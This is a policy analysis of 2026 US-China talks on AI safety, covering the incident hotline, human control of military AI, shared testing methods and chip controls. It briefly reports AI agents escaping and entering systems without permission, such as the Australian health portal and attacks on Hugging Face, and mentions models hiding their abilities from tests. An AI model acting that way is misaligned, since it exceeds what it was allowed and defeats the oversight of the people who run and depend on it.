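| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI | Meet |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Meet again in November and set up the channel |
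| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By an American account, people should be involved in major military decisions that use AI | Nothing in writing |

### What the promises amount to

The promise President Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima was the most definite of these because it covered one specific decision. They agreed that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning to give AI that decision, so the promise required little change from either.

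The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that neither government mentioned this in any written statement after the talks. The understanding therefore rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer, and he didn't define "major" or "involved".

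Those words matter because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. Unless the limits are clear, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. The American armed forces had a near miss, which CNN reported in September and CCTV retold. Although people were involved throughout, officers were about to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it carried nuclear material. A last check showed that a chatbot had helped write the report and had got the cargo wrong.

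On the day Bessent described the military understanding, President Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump may have meant the military understanding, the incident channel or something new.

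The two governments describe the incident channel in almost the same words but disagree about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI".

It is also unclear whether the channel works yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already operating. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. Both could be right if officials have exchanged contact details but have not written rules.

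Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were to lead the next round of the dialogue on 27 November, a date that both governments had confirmed, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi planned to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. They appear to have left tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce for that summit, so they would have to divide their attention between those issues and AI.

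### Who talks to whom

In Geneva, American technical experts faced a Chinese delegation made up largely of diplomats. The makeup of the 2026 dialogue is also a problem, because economic officials run it. The two sides held the opening session during their eighth round of trade consultations, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, but CCTV describes the Geneva meeting the same way, which suggests that the new talks inherited little from the old ones.

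He Lifeng's role could help Chinese safety advocates. As a vice premier, he outranks the ministries that write AI rules, so he can pass on a warning more effectively than the foreign ministry could. But he is also responsible for the economy, so he will naturally ask what each precaution would cost. There is no public sign that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads on AI regulation, is taking part.

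The American side is also divided. The Treasury leads the talks, but the government's testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, and the two departments' heads disagree about selling chips to China. Trump has also sent conflicting messages. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the United Nations in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In the same week, Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a system for warning China about AI incidents. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

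A warning system also depends on people outside either government. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then need a shared threshold for telling each other about an incident, and technical staff to judge whether it had been crossed.

The Australian case shows why a company has to detect and report an incident before American officials can warn Beijing. By CCTV's account, an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's health data portal in June 2026, but OpenAI didn't notice until August and didn't tell Australia until 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials would have had nothing to report for most of the summer, however good their connection to Beijing.

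### Shared exposure

One argument for cooperation is that some AI accidents and crimes would hurt both countries. A pathogen designed with an AI model would spread across borders. Criminals can use an open-weight model from Hangzhou against a hospital in Shanghai as easily as against one in Chicago. Cyber defence also already draws on models from both countries. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used an open Chinese model instead, as its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council, according to Roytburg.

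Geoffrey Hinton made the same argument to a Chinese audience in CCTV's programme. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about nearly everything in the 1950s, he said, but cooperated on preventing nuclear war because neither wanted one. No country wants AI to take over either. This is a good reason for the United States and China to want the same outcome, but it doesn't settle how they would share the burden, and it has little effect on someone who thinks a takeover is impossible.

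Escaped agents also create a danger that neither government can remove alone, because one could mistake an accident for an attack by the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche warned that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

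A warning that only calls an incident an accident may not reassure Beijing much, because Washington could send the same message to disguise an attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI agent on American servers breaks into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington then tells them it was an accident. Suppose it would send that message after 80 percent of real accidents, but also after 40 percent of attacks. The message would then lower the chance of an attack, as Beijing sees it, from 50 percent to about 33 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.6).

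If Washington also hands over the agent's logs and shuts the agent down within the hour, the chance of an attack falls from 50 percent to about 6 percent (0.025 ÷ 0.425), assuming Washington would do this after 80 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks. A useful channel therefore has to carry evidence that engineers can check, as well as assurances from diplomats.

The hotline could even make an undetected accident look more like an attack. Once Beijing expects a message after most accidents, it will treat silence as suspicious. In the first example, silence would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 75 percent. But Washington may be silent because the company hasn't noticed that its agent escaped. The hotline could therefore make things worse unless companies detect such incidents quickly.

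Supporters often cite the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which carried written messages. The two governments came close to war over Cuba in 1962, partly because they couldn't communicate quickly. They signed an agreement to create the line in June 1963 and began using it that August. They could move fast because officials in both capitals already knew what they would be writing about. Unlike a missile launch, an AI incident needs a definition. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

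Kyle Chan suggested to VOA that the two sides would start with incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly if an incident involved the systems that control nuclear weapons.

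The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks. This would take few resources, would not require either side to trust the other, and would help with everything else on the agenda. But it would be harder than it sounds, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and because TC260 regularly lists American export controls as a safety risk, which Washington would never agree to sign. A shorter glossary of events, such as "an agent copies itself to a server without permission", might avoid these arguments, because engineers can recognise an event whatever they think of its political importance.

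### Sharing safety technology with a rival

The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cold War example of locks on nuclear weapons. American cities were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't fire a missile at them, and Moscow could install the locks without admitting that it had a problem, letting in inspectors or giving up any warheads.

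A few AI safety tools resemble those locks. Better methods for storing a model's weights securely, or for cutting off an escaped agent's access to other computers, protect everyone and add little to what the model can do. The comparison is weaker for the problem that worries scientists most, which is making AI systems reliably follow instructions. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but a method that solves this problem also makes an AI system a better product and a more useful weapon. An American official could reasonably want China to have the first kind of tool but hesitate over the second.

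### Safety in parallel

Sheehan builds his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", around this kind of sharing. Each country would keep developing AI as fast as it liked, and would reduce the risks because its own security required it. They would meet to help each other make AI systems safer and to learn what precautions the other side was taking. Officials would discuss new threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities, and scholars could discuss less sensitive subjects in Track II talks. A binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary.

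Sheehan expects each side to have something to teach the other. American researchers have worked on the safety of the most capable models for longer. Chinese officials have more practice at registering and testing models, and he thinks they have done it without slowing innovation much. The United States shouldn't copy China's controls on speech, but it could learn from how China updates its technical standards.

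Bessent has adopted part of this agenda. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." As EconoTimes notes, China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention this work.

The proposal doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions. Sheehan sees the talks as a way to build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks. Suppose an American asks a Chinese official how China tests whether a model is hiding its abilities. An official who has worked on the problem can describe which tests failed and why, while one who hasn't will probably repeat a sentence from a policy document. Either way, the American learns something about how well the official understands the problem without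 having to believe a promise.

Judging a government by the experts it sends to talks works better for detecting ignorance than bad faith. A government that understood the danger but had decided to race anyway would send equally impressive experts. Sheehan accepts that knowledge doesn't guarantee action, and he would combine what officials learn in the talks with a careful assessment of the other side's interests.

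The proposal also doesn't require safety advocates in China to defeat the development-first camp. An official who cares only about growth still has reason to want a test that catches an agent before it deletes a bank's records. An engineer at Alibaba can adopt such a test even if no one in Beijing changes their mind about superintelligence. In terms of the five links from American signal to Chinese conduct, useful information can reach a Chinese laboratory without helping anyone win a political argument.

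But this only covers precautions that cost little or recoup their cost. When a test shows that a company should withhold a valuable model, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss, and the balance between the camps matters again. Sheehan's second purpose also requires some trust, because talks can reduce Chinese fears of a reckless American race only if Chinese officials believe at least some of what they hear about American precautions.

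### Chips, secrets and prestige

China might realistically offer to do more on safety in return for better chips. Chinese delegates in Geneva wanted relief from export controls, and Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington in September. She adds that Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, warned at the Security Council that week against using safety as a reason to keep technology from other countries.

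Sheehan recommends keeping AI safety and chips apart, and walking away if China's officials want only chips. He thinks safety work done as a concession would be half-hearted, and that AI safety is too hard a problem for that. The two sides seem to have kept the subjects apart in New York, where they didn't discuss limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the Reuters account in Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). But Bessent and He handle both subjects, and their presidents can link the two at any time. When Trump announced his joint guardrails, he also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". New controls that week had already reminded Beijing that the two subjects are hard to separate.

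Testing methods pose a different risk, since knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. A good test of whether a model can design a pathogen lists the difficult steps and perhaps the right answers. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so the figures are best read as an illustration of how much larger the safety gain should be.

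Officials can also choose how much detail to share. They could say that they test whether AI models help with pathogens, describe how they run the tests, or hand over the questions and answers. Disclosing that the tests exist reveals almost nothing, but the questions and answers could be dangerous if misused. Sheehan recommends discussing general approaches when technical details seem too risky to share. This is sensible, but it limits the benefit, because a Chinese laboratory that has never run such a test needs the details most.

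Many promises would be impossible to check. Satellites can't show whether an officer approved a strike or just watched a computer order it. The reply is that some promises need little checking because each side would want to keep them anyway. Generals, for example, don't want a machine to start a war without them. This argument is strong for nuclear weapons, where launching a few seconds earlier rarely seems worth the risk of a mistake, but weaker for drones or missile defence, where the side that waits for a person to decide may lose.

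According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei told the Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The ban is an odd place to begin if verification is the difficulty, because a small laboratory is easier to hide than a data centre, but no government could openly defend breaking it.

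Beijing may also want the talks mainly for prestige. Xi's remarks in Washington about human control echoed what several speakers had told the Security Council the day before. According to Roytburg, this let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. The talks also allowed Trump to announce a success in Shenzhen and to claim in September that China shared his dislike of new rules.

Prestige is a poor motive for difficult work, as CnAISDA's lack of staff suggests, but talks held for prestige can still have value. An accurate warning about an escaped agent is just as useful if the Chinese official who sends it joined the talks to look responsible. Prestige can also give both sides a reason to continue, because whichever side closes the channel will look reckless. The danger is that both governments will count meetings as progress. The experts VOA interviewed set a modest standard for success,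 an initial exchange about recent incidents and safety practices, but the public record of the September session doesn't show even that.

### Should America get further ahead first?

Amodei argues that democracies should secure a lead because they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Trump was blunter after the Washington summit, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

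The argument has merit because a country that is well ahead can spend months on a safety problem without losing its lead, and it negotiates from a better position. Chris McGuire told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. If he is right, a wider gap might make Beijing more willing to accept limits, but it could equally make Beijing more desperate. Confidence may also help in Washington. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve the discussions.

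Zilan Qian replies that no lead will ever feel large enough, and Trump's remarks support her. He said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", about twice what most estimates suggest, and gave it as a reason to share less. So a president who thinks he is far ahead may agree to talk, as Chan says, but still refuse to give anything up.

If the United States tries to secure a lead before slowing down, the lead it wants may grow with the technology. Suppose, hypothetically, that it is seven months ahead but would feel safe slowing down only with a lead of nine. Tighter controls then raise the lead to thirteen months, but by that time the models are more powerful, the prospect of China having them is more frightening, and Washington wants fifteen. The United States has gained six months and still doesn't slow down. Someone who favours securing a lead first could avoid this problem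 by stating in advance how large a lead is enough and what the United States would do on reaching it.

Timing is another problem for Amodei, who feared in September that a more dangerous swarm of agents could appear within six to twelve months. Chip controls take time to work because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have. If building a longer lead takes a year, the danger could arrive before the United States has gained any extra time.

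If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers would have less American work to copy during a pause, the American lead may also shrink more slowly than Amodei's arithmetic implies. The United States would then have less reason to worry about slowing down first.

Much of the safety agenda wouldn't slow AI development. Telling China that an AI agent has escaped, or agreeing on what to call such an event, wouldn't reduce the United States' lead. Amodei's own proposals at the Security Council start with agreements of this kind. His argument applies to limits on the pace of AI, so it isn't a reason to delay a hotline until the United States is further ahead.

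### Four forms of cooperation compared

Possible agreements differ in what they would require of the two governments, and one that is easy to negotiate may be hard to carry out in China.

| Form | Trust needed | What the other side must verify | Support needed inside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Some: each side must take a warning seriously | The details of an incident, partly from its own networks | Security officials, and companies that report promptly |
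| Exchange of testing methods | Little about intentions, some about misuse | Almost nothing, since each side can try the test itself | Technical experts with permission to speak |
| Matched domestic rules | Little, if each side would want the rule anyway | Whether the other enforces its published rules | Regulators who can overcome companies and economic planners |
| A binding limit on AI development | A great deal, unless inspections replace it | What happens inside data centres | The top leadership, against the development-first camp |

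Incident warnings suit the people who already have power in Beijing. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, wants a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning, and he doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to want to know about an American AI agent inside a Chinese network. Sending warnings is harder than receiving them, because a Chinese official would have to tell a rival government that a Chinese model had escaped, perhaps before the company had admitted it to its own regulator. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

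Exchanging methods requires the least political change, but individual scientists have to take a risk. A Chinese expert who tells Americans about a weakness in a Chinese model could later have to explain the conversation to the security ministry, and an American may not know whether it is legal to talk to a blacklisted Chinese institute. Written permission for named experts to discuss specific subjects would help more than another declaration in favour of cooperation.

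The United States and China could adopt matching rules under their own laws, without signing an agreement. Both might, for example, require developers to test whether a model can help with pathogens before releasing it. Each country could read the other's rules, though it would be harder to tell whether officials enforced them. A Chinese regulator would first have to persuade colleagues that the rule was worth its burdens. An American signal has the best chance of strengthening safety advocates at this stage, because an American law would show that a leading AI industry can operate under the rule. Washington hasn't set that example, since the White House accord with American companies is voluntary. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on AI agents.

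The forms of cooperation also depend on one another. Incident warnings look like the easiest agreement, but they rely on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. Triolo's proposal to require such reports is a small case of matched domestic rules. If neither country adopts it, the people handling the warnings on each side will learn about many incidents from news reports.

A binding limit would require nearly every other form of cooperation first. To cap the size of training runs, the two governments would have to agree on a number, let someone count the calculations in their data centres, and decide how to respond to violations. They would also have to ask their most valuable companies to give up revenue. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sheehan doesn't expect one soon either, although he concedes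 that his more modest approach may not be enough if the technology becomes dangerous fast enough. Limiting what models can do, instead of how large they are, would avoid some of the counting, but it would require tests that both governments accept, and they haven't yet published even a shared definition of an incident.
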